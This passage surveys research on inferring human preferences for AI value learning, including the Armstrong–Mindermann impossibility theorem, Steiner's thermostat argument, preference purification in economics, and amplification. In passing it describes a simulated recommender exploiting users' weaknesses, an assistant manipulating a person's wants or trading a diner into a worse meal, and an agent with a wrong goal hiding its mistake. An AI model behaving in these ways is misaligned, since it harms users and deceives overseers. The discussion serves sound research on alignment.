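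Researchers disagree about how good Centaur is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that it predicts people's choices accurately but that the behaviour it generates on its own systematically diverges from theirs. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a January 2026 study which argues that the model learned statistical shortcuts in its training data. Prediction is also starting to take less compute. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion, on a decision experiment that was not in the smaller model's training data. But even a perfect predictor would not show what the shopper prefers.

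Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur would probably learn equally well from creatures that repeated actions more often when they went unrewarded, because it can fit almost any regular pattern. They also point out that "bounded rationality" means something only if somebody specifies the bounds. Centaur reproduces people's mistakes but does not identify which of their choices are mistakes.

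Good prediction can even be harmful on its own. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a video recommender that earns a reward whenever a user watches to the end. Some features of each video match what the user enjoys, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but its average value to them was −2.4, on a scale where doing something else is worth 0. A recommender that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but its average value was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong built the harm of wasted time into the simulation, so these figures only illustrate the danger and can't be used to measure it.

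### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They write R for a reward function, with values between −1 and 1, and p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from it. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and all of their biases. The observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

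p(R) = π

The first result is that any policy π is compatible with any reward function under some planner. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives, which proves the claim. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with a desire for health, a desire for lung cancer, or a desire unrelated to smoking, provided the observer makes a suitable assumption about how well or badly the smoker pursues it.

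Three "degenerate" pairs matter for the rest of the argument, because anyone who knows the policy can construct them immediately.

One explanation of the smoker's behaviour is that she is perfectly rational. Let π be her policy, which specifies what she does in each state. Let Rπ be the reward function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other, and let g be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Then g(Rπ) = π, so on this account nothing she does is a mistake. She earns 1 for smoking after dinner and also for telling her friend that she wishes she could stop.

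Another planner-reward pair describes a person with no preferences. Her reward is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces π whatever the reward. She smokes and complains about smoking, but neither matters to her.

The last pair describes a perfectly anti-rational smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −g always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function −Rπ gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternatives, so she always chooses the action she hates.

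The same trick works on the account most people would accept, in which she wants to quit and cravings get the better of her. Call this reasonable pair (p*, R*). Reversing both parts gives

−p*(−R*) = p*(R*) = π

so a person with exactly the opposite desires and an exactly opposite way of pursuing them would behave identically. This is the general form of the negative β in the noisy rationality formula. The five accounts agree about everything the smoker will ever do, but they call for very different kinds of help:

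| Account of the smoker | Planner | Reward | What a helpful assistant would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to quit but gives in to cravings | p* | R* | Help her stop |
| Perfectly rational | g | Rπ | Keep her supplied |
| No preferences | always returns π | 0 | Anything at all |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −g | −Rπ | Take away her cigarettes, and her breakfast too |
| Reasonable account with the signs reversed | −p* | −R* | Encourage her to smoke more |

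Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, and an observer can often narrow down a rational person's reward by watching them in more environments. Neither point helps here, since the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every environment.

### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that doesn't know which account is right might still look for a cautious policy that does fairly well under all of them. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, if any reward function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

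They took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), where Tom Everitt and colleagues proved it for a system that sees a corrupted version of its true reward. The idea is to pair each reward function with its reverse. Suppose the assistant's policy earns G under R, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. Under −R it earns −G, and the best possible total is −m. Its two regrets are

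M − G and G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The most that any policy could lose under R is also M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

For example, suppose that getting the smoker to stop is worth +10 under the reasonable account and keeping her supplied is worth −10, and that the reversed account swaps these values. Compared with the best policy under whichever account is true, an assistant that makes her stop will lose either nothing or 20. One that stays neutral scores 0 and will lose 10 either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result about proportions. If a system has no idea which of two states carries the reward, it can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value.

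The bound is proved but not very surprising. Everitt and colleagues say the same of their own version, because if every kind of corruption is possible, what the system observes has effectively no connection with the truth. The worst case also treats a desire for lung cancer as no less plausible than a desire for health. An observer who thought some accounts more likely than others could do much better on average, so the important question is where those probabilities would come from.

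### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever endless theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. A NIPS reviewer (2018) thought Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not help here.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Building a degenerate pair from the policy takes only a few more lines of code, so these pairs can't be much more complex than the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair in complexity. Turning the reasonable pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so those two pairs have nearly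 the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results on the condition that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that the operations they use are short in it. The condition is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the correct account of the smoker is a single character. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The remaining step is a conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. Their best argument is that any serious account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to imply how large this error is for each product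 and each person, while the degenerate pairs imply that it is zero or the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that whether behaviour reflects a want or a mistake depends on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational. Philosophers and economists have also spent thousands of years looking for a simple rule to separate wants from mistakes, without finding one.

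Even if the reasonable pair is very complex, these arguments don't rule out that it is the shortest way to generate the smoker's policy, which is very complex too. If it is, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest program for each would contain the reasonable pair. Even small differences in length can matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a pair ten bits shorter than its opposite is about 1,000 times as probable. The proofs allow a difference of this size, but they don't guarantee that the right pair would be the shorter one.

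The conjecture is still plausible. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of "a complicated mess of interacting process", which evolution shaped for reproduction. We have no particular reason to expect the shortest program for such a mess to contain one part that represents what a person wants and another that pursues it. If it doesn't, any account that separates the two will be longer than the shortest program.

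A natural fix is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, since a brain has limited time to make decisions. This penalty seems to count against the rational smoker, because her greedy planner tries every available action and has to work out what she would actually do in order to score each one. It doesn't count against the person with no preferences, whose planner runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the other degenerate pairs by letting the planner read the reward function's code and skip the repeated work, but they only sketch this proof.

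Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple also fails, because a reward of zero is the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which a smoker has no preferences in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the other half.

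### Assumptions that people share

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is.

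The models of human limits already contain such assumptions. A researcher who requires β to be positive rules out the anti-rational smoker by assumption. Gorman and Armstrong give more everyday examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing; and moral values take priority over tastes. They think a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

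Some readers suspect that a few obvious rules would be enough to exclude the wrong reward functions. In a discussion of Armstrong's informal version of the theorem, a commenter noted that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If we assume that people holding knives generally act on their wants, which few would dispute, this observation seems to rule out the reversed reward and the empty one. Armstrong agreed that these are easy to exclude, but replied that many other wrong reward functions, also simpler than the right one, would remain. He argued that anyone who added enough rules to exclude them all would in effect have written the right one by hand. Nobody in the exchange had a worked-out set of rules to test, so it is still unclear how many would be enough.

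In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes to extract the assumptions that people already use. He calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because, he argues, people's models of each other are very similar. For instance, people largely agree about who is angry, and that being drunk makes someone less rational. A system that learned these shared models could apply them to anyone.

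A commenter objected that the algorithm by which people read each other's preferences is just as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong accepted that it was no easier, but didn't think it was insoluble. One practical advantage of the proposal is that a system would need to learn the shared model only once. Its weakness is that people agree most where help is least needed. Most people would say that the smoker wants to quit, but they would agree less about a contented smoker of 80, or a lawyer who works every weekend and says she loves it. The commenter also pointed out that people's current judgements about each other can be wrong by their own standards, so a system that copied those judgements would copy the errors too.

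### Asking people and looking inside them

The smoker's statement that she would like to quit is part of her behaviour, so it is already in her policy and cannot by itself reveal what she wants. It fits a rational smoker who values saying that she wants to quit, and it also fits a person with no preferences who says it for no reason. Treating the statement as a report of her wants requires assuming that people usually mean it when they say such things.

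This assumption is modest, and in the smoker's case it is mostly enough to infer her preferences. It's less reliable elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values, and that people sometimes reverse their view of which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Companies have also found that statements are a poor guide to behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix first used customers' ratings and later switched to measuring what they watched, which served its business better. If the smoker says at breakfast that she wants to quit and at midnight that she has changed her mind, an assistant that relies on her statements has to choose between them.

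Evidence from inside the brain is more promising in principle, because the theorem covers only what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for a poker player who has a strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. In the first, she wants his money, so she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the second, she wants to charm him by losing, so she estimates her chance of winning from how confident he seems and calls if it is below half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see which version of the player wants the money.

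That is easy because the programs have variables with names like "board" and "P_win". Neurons have no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. Armstrong suggests looking for moments when a person imagines a situation and tags some outcome as better or worse, and treating these tags as the raw material of preferences. A commenter who otherwise liked this approach doubted that brain science could do it within ten years. They also noted that someone imagining another person's feelings has that person's tags in their head as well as their own. Armstrong admitted that for now his appeal to neuroscience was closer to science fiction.

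Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better than those of the original language model, even though Centaur was trained only on behaviour. This links brain activity to choices but doesn't identify any of that activity as a want. Even a perfect scan of the smoker might reveal both a strong craving and a strong wish to be rid of it, and somebody would still have to decide which one an assistant should serve. Brain evidence would rule out many accounts that behaviour can't, but it would not remove the need for a normative assumption.

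Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases and preferences together from data, which requires further assumptions about where the data can be trusted. Others take the theorem as a hint that people have no determinate preferences.

### Aligning with a policy

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, would rather not extract a utility function at all. In *Policy Alignment*, he points out that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour is ambiguous, because her choices don't separate what she believes from what she cares about. A smoker who ignores the warning on the packet may think cancer is very unlikely, or she may not care much what happens to her if she gets it. Her choices depend roughly on the probability multiplied by the stakes, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has the same weight as a 10% chance of losing 100. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker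 showed that a rational agent's probabilities and utilities can be traded off against each other in a similar way without changing any of its decisions.

Value learning normally aims to keep the person's utilities and replace her beliefs with the AI's better ones. Demski proposes to keep both. The AI would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s | the AI does a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world s, and both P and U belong to the person. Since only the combination matters, the AI never has to separate them.

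The two approaches lead to different actions when the person and the AI disagree about the facts. Suppose an AI is confident that a plan will turn out well by the person's standards, the person is confident that it will be a disaster, and there is no time to investigate. A value learner carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI doesn't, because the person wouldn't want it to. Demski considers the policy-aligned AI safer, since a value learner can always overrule people if it is sure enough that they are mistaken.

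Critics in the discussion replied that this caution would make an AI less useful. One of them argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how should obviously buy the ticket. Demski answered that it should, but only if the person believes the AI is reliable about lotteries. The same critic worried that an AI limited to human beliefs could never do better than a human. Demski replied that it could search through far more plans than a person, and could use any algorithm whose conclusions the person trusts more than her own. The critic also saw an opening for manipulation, because an AI that can win approval by explaining its plans has some power to change the beliefs it is supposed to follow.

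Policy alignment addresses the problem of telling beliefs from wants, but not the problem of telling wants from mistakes. Demski sets irrationality aside when he states the proposal, and he acknowledges that an AI would still have to work out which of a person's beliefs are irrational, much as a value learner has to do for utilities. At midnight the smoker would want her assistant to order cigarettes, but at breakfast she would want it to have refused. Her policy includes both wishes, and the assistant can't act on either without assuming the other is a mistake.

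## The view that people are not agents, even weak ones

The smoker could have a definite set of wants even though, by the impossibility theorem, her behaviour can't identify it. Charlie Steiner doubts that she has one. On his view, an observer who knew every physical fact about her would still have several workable descriptions of what she wants, and none of them would be the true one. Better evidence or better assumptions might uncover wants that are merely hidden, but if she has no single set of wants, somebody has to decide which description an assistant should act on.

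### The thermostat argument

Steiner's example is a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one output that turns on the furnace when the sensor reads below the dial. We would naturally describe it as wanting the house to be at 20 degrees. Then someone blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs. The thermostat does nothing about this, so it now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at 20 degrees.

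Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these the thermostat really wanted, because the wanting was only part of the observer's description. The observer can revise the description to cover blocked vents and other changes, but each revision makes it more mechanical, until it becomes something like "it wants to raise the output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial". The word "wants" then adds nothing, and the observer might as well use physics.

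Steiner applies the same reasoning to himself. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. But when offered Doritos, he eats them, so a better description is that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would act as if he wanted more heroin, and an observer would need anatomy and chemistry to predict that. Each description works in its own range of environments, and he sees no fact that makes one level of detail the right one for finding his true values.

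Unlike the thermostat, Alice passes the test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because she would walk another way if the cafe moved. One commenter also objected that people can introspect on their desires, while a thermostat can't. Steiner replied that introspection is good at producing talk about desires but much worse at producing a ranking of possible states of the world. His argument also allows for people being more complex than thermostats, since it depends only on their apparent goals shifting with their surroundings, as Alice's did when she came near the donut shop.

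Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, replied that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it and is therefore an agent with respect to that thing. Someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to build an AI, or to refrain from building one. She added that a model of people as complicated thermostats would never predict that a person would write an essay about people being complicated thermostats.

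Steiner answered that a simulation of every particle in a person's body would predict the essay without any reference to goals. Taylor accepted this, but pointed out that no human could use such a model. Anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player by assuming that Kasparov wants to win, but only someone as good at chess as he is could predict it from the workings of his mind.

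Steiner then clarified that people do want things in the ordinary sense, because "he wants lunch" is a useful way to predict what someone will do. He was denying that there is a "unique, privileged function" from their physical state to their wants. He can still call a plan for AI bad based on how he currently models himself, without assuming that this model is final.

The two ended with fairly similar views. Taylor agreed that nobody could identify such a privileged want from a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy, which might specify how to strike a bargain between a person's conflicting wants. She still thought that some models of a person are better than others, and that the brain must have some way of weighing them that researchers could study. Her reply shows that people who build AI can't avoid talking about wants, but not that those wants are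 consistent or extend to situations nobody has faced. Taylor called the problem of extending them to new situations "pretty serious".

### People as several competing parts

Steiner also suggested that a good model of a person might have no single component for wanting, but several parts that share that role and conflict or cooperate depending on the context. Armstrong had a similar disagreement with Dylan Hadfield-Menell about corporations. Employees often act in their own interests, so a company doesn't behave like a rational maximiser of shareholder value. Hadfield-Menell asked whether an observer could still deduce, from the company's behaviour and internal structure, that shareholder value is its true goal. Armstrong objected that the employees have goals too.

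Armstrong made the objection precise by describing a robot that has to put object A into storage. Object B is in the way, so the robot's top level of planning passes the job of moving it to a lower level, which turns on a radio before gripping B. Armstrong wrote two programs that would produce this behaviour. In one, the lower level falsely believes that the radio will help it grip B. In the other, it has a second goal, enjoyment, and turns on the radio for that.

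The first program has one goal and makes one mistake. Someone who has read every line of the second can still say that the robot wants A in storage, wants music, or wants some mixture of the two. Reading the code showed which version of the poker player wanted the money, but it doesn't settle what this robot wants. Armstrong says the answer might depend on whether the lower level is more like a human employee taking orders from a manager or a module in a brain that the rest of the brain doesn't endorse.

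Preferences about preferences could help determine what a system wants. If another part of the robot kept recommending that the enjoyment goal be removed, Armstrong would take this as strong evidence that the robot as a whole wants only storage. In a modern company, by contrast, the legal department may insist on decent working conditions even at some cost to shareholders. Where a system has no such higher-level preferences, he thinks many answers are equally valid.

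The pseudonymous writer orthonormal (2017), in *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, offers a model simple enough to calculate with. A person consists of three parts, and each part ranks the possible outcomes. If one option beats all the others in at least two of the rankings, the person takes it. Otherwise the parts are deadlocked and the person picks at random. Suppose a diner's three parts care about health, taste and thrift:

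| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Salad | Soup | Donut |
| Taste | Donut | Salad | Soup |
| Thrift | Soup | Donut | Salad |

Between salad and soup, she takes the salad, because health and taste agree on it. Between soup and a donut, health and thrift choose the soup. Between a donut and salad, taste and thrift choose the donut. She makes each of these choices the same way every time, and together they form a circle. To represent them with a utility function, an observer would need

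U(salad) > U(soup) > U(donut) > U(salad)

and no numbers satisfy this.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care what she eats. If she faces each of the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting utilities are all equal, so the model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either food in a pair. In fact, she has a firm preference in each pair and always chooses the same food.

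An assistant could also harm her while getting her approval at every step. Suppose there is also a smaller salad at the same price, which all three parts rank just below the full salad. She starts with the full salad. The assistant offers her a donut instead, and taste and thrift accept. It offers soup for the donut, and health and thrift accept. It then offers the smaller salad for the soup, and health and taste accept. She ends up with something that every part of her ranks below what she had. The assistant fails a test that orthonormal suggests for value-learning algorithms, which is that an algorithm should not bring about an outcome when it could have brought about another that all three parts prefer.

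*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer method that keeps a person's values separate. The algorithm first learns how well each option serves each value, then how a particular person combines the values. In the paper's example the combination is 2x + y, so one value counts twice as much as the other. An assistant learns more about the person's reasons from this than from a single utility. But a weighted sum still gives every option one number, so it can't reproduce the diner's circular preferences.

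### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same difficulty when they measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given a mug and considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

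Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that it assumes an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Value learning often uses a similar model, with a reward function inside a faulty planner.

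Their main argument concerns Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts need not settle which he should choose. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whichever item is in front, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's errors may therefore leave his choices as dependent on the counter display as before. An economist could insist that a truly rational person ranks all options, but then SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, which wouldn't reveal what Joe wants.

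Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Price is a standard for judging these choices that doesn't depend on the customer's state of mind. Infante and colleagues see no comparable standard for judging a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without an inner agent by defining welfare in terms of choices, whatever the objectives behind them. Roughly, x is better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold across all circumstances that a planner regards as irrelevant, such as the way the options are presented. Where the person's choices conflict, the economist leaves the options unranked.

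Suppose one person valued the mug at $3.12 in one situation and $7.12 in the other, the two medians in the experiment. In both situations she would choose the mug over $2, and $8 over the mug, so P* ranks those pairs. For sums between $3.12 and $7.12, her choice depends on the situation, so P* ranks neither the mug nor the money higher. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* never contains cycles, and that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

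P* can leave many options unranked, though. When all four dishes are on offer, the diner's parts are deadlocked and she picks at random. Because she sometimes takes the smaller salad when the full one is available, P* doesn't rank the full salad above it. Bernheim and Rangel mention an alternative by Green and Hojman, who explain odd choices as compromises between conflicting preferences and rank one option above another when all those preferences agree. This sensibly ranks the full salad above the smaller one, but an economist has to know what the conflicting preferences are before using it.

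To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. Infante and colleagues regard this as another way of purifying preferences. For the smoker, the result would depend on which choices to discard, and her choices alone can't settle that. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that some people would trust a decision made in advance, because temptation wasn't affecting it, while others would trust the decision made in the moment, because only then does a person properly appreciate the reward.

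Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations in his alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still holds that most of the field relies on an inner agent with no grounding in psychology. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes a middle position, in which purification relies on structural rationality, meaning coherence among a person's attitudes, and needs no hidden reasoner. This would remove the inner agent, but it wouldn't by itself settle cases like Joe's, where cake and fruit may each fit coherently with everything else he cares about.

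Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model and act on it, without claiming that the patient had those consistent preferences all along. Steiner gives similar advice for value learning. He thinks an AI will have to learn a certain kind of story about human desires, and may have to learn from people how they tell such stories. He also expects the stories to break down when a powerful system searches a vast range of possible environments for the best one.

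### Values that don't reduce to preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a less drastic claim than Steiner. They accept that people are agents who act for reasons, and they recommend modelling people's limited resources for thinking. But they reject "preferentism", a cluster of views which hold that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or of everyone combined.

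Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, among other things, that people's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, but they aren't equally good to her, because adding $100 to one of them wouldn't decide the matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

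If she wavers evenly between the two countries, a noisy-rationality model assigns them equal utility, and an assistant could then toss a coin for her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how training data can hide such gaps. People who compare options for a machine learning system often have to pick one, even when they find the options incomparable. The paper models them as combining several hidden utilities whose weights vary somewhat, so their choices vary more when the utilities conflict. Wavering could then indicate a hard choice rather than indifference.

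Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a preference carries too little information. It records only that one thing ranks above another, whereas concepts such as health, beauty and honesty also describe what is good about a thing. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, combines the evaluations where the context allows, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. De Font-Reaulx also wanted AI to learn why people value things, but his formula adds up all the reasons on one scale.

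A defender of expected utility theory can reply that gaps in preferences leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone has no preference between two jobs, A and B. She might swap A for B and then B for a worse-paid version of A. Drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which rules out the second swap. They add that many utility functions are too hard to maximise in practice.

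They don't want to abandon reward functions altogether. When buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single number can represent how good an option is. This becomes a problem for assistants that work across many parts of someone's life over a long period. Those assistants should instead follow the norms of a social role, that of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those norms.

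In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps with a hard choice by informing the person, without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. When the smoker asks for cigarettes at midnight, such an assistant might remind her of what she said at breakfast and then leave the decision to her. It wouldn't have to settle which wish is her true preference, but it would still need norms about when to remind her and when to keep quiet.

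Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this when they train language models on human feedback. The people giving feedback mostly judge how helpful or truthful an answer is, not what they would like for themselves. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current fine-tuning methods still treat human preferences as homogeneous and static, even though Lambert concedes that preferences constantly drift.

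### What an AI could aim at instead

Joel Saarinen has reviewed several proposals for choosing well when there is no fixed set of human values to learn. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's approach is to combine the judgements of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose someone is deciding how much of her income to save for retirement, and her selves value the options as follows:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
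| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 |

With equal weights, saving 10% scores higher, by about 6.7 to 6.3. If her future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, saving 15% scores higher, by 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests what to consider when setting the weights, such as how much a past self sacrificed and how many beliefs and hopes a future self will share with her, but he gives no fixed rule. Saarinen objects that the method does not exclude a future self with terrible values.

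Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms start from the difficulty of comparing how much different people care about something. Suppose two people want the last cookie. Each estimates how much is at stake for one of them relative to the other, and they take turns moving their estimates closer until they agree. The cookie then goes to the person with more at stake on the agreed scale. The result is a convention that could have turned out differently. A similar procedure among the diner's three parts would be one version of the bargaining that Taylor mentioned. But agreement doesn't make an outcome good, and Saarinen points out that two people with a chance to rob a bank could agree to rob it.

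In Demski's more elaborate proposal, people choose a task and specify several groups of AI systems that they expect to behave safely on it, with a way of scoring the systems in each group. The best-scoring few percent go through to the next round, where one system proposes a new group and another proposes how to score it. The process repeats until further rounds make no difference. Each system picks at random among the best few percent of actions, because the single highest-scoring action often exploits a flaw in the scoring. Saarinen considers this the most promising of the three proposals, since it aims to improve on people's initial standards without treating any standard as final. He also thinks it would be hard to implement, and every round builds on people's initial judgement of what is safe.

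Work from 2025 and 2026 puts more emphasis on agreement between people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI should follow principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation, and should approximate those principles when time or computing power is short. The proposal resembles the negotiated norms of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but the paper defines mutual benefit in terms of people's preferences or welfare. If those preferences are incomplete or circular, it may be unclear which agreement benefits them.

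*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares the objection to preferentism but warns that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. It proposes an objective minimum standard that no negotiation can override, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have. The standard doesn't depend on whether people are agents, but someone needs the authority to set it, and those whose values it excludes are unlikely to accept that authority.

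An assistant that talks to the people it serves also needs some way to tell good advice from manipulation, because if people's wants are unsettled, the assistant can help settle them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews attempts to define the difference and finds none that solves the problem. Intuitively, people say that someone has been manipulated when that person's action traces back to someone else's free will rather than their own. Byrnes thinks this intuition falsely treats a person's will as having no earlier causes, and that a sufficiently capable AI would recognize the error.

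The technical definitions Byrnes considers have different faults. Developers could penalise an AI for changing what a person wants, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling someone a true fact can also change what they want. Developers could instead build an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be poor at explaining anything new and difficult, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and people's beliefs are entangled with their desires. The remaining option is to rely on people's own judgement of which conversations are good for them, but he worries that an AI could gradually shift that judgement too. Most people would say an assistant had advised the smoker well if it talked her into quitting, but had manipulated her if it talked her out of wanting to quit, even if it told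 her only true things in both cases.

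## The view that human judgement should be amplified

The regretful smoker might work out what she wants if she had a free week, a good doctor and a patient friend to talk to. An AI that relied on inverse reinforcement learning would have to predict the outcome of that week from her current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons against trying this. Researchers would need an accurate model of human thinking to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits, and that model would be extremely complex. They also couldn't identify the right model from behaviour, which is the easy goal inference problem again.

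Their alternative, amplification, is to give her the help of AI assistants, then train an AI on what she decides. Nobody has to state the goal in advance, because it is implicit in how she splits up a question and weighs the answers, and the AI learns it while learning to do the task. Steiner doubts that she had a definite preference before she started thinking, but this matters less under amplification, since the AI learns from the conclusion she reaches with help.

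### From approval to HCH

The idea grew out of Christiano's earlier attempts to design an AI that doesn't pursue long-term goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In a game of chess, Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, even if another move is more likely to win.

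Christiano expected such an agent to fail gently. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do half-hearted work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might have a reason to hide the mistake.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes, though. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if he drives across it, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Now suppose Hugh would rate the detour at 0.999 if the bridge is sound, because it only wastes a few minutes. The detour's expected rating becomes

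0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.999

and Arthur takes it. He needs no model of Hugh's mistakes to get this right, but he does need Hugh to rate a small inconvenience very differently from a disaster.

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents, narrow value learners and imitation learners (which do what the user would tell them to do) as "act-based" agents. These agents aim to do what the user wants done now and leave long-term planning to the user.

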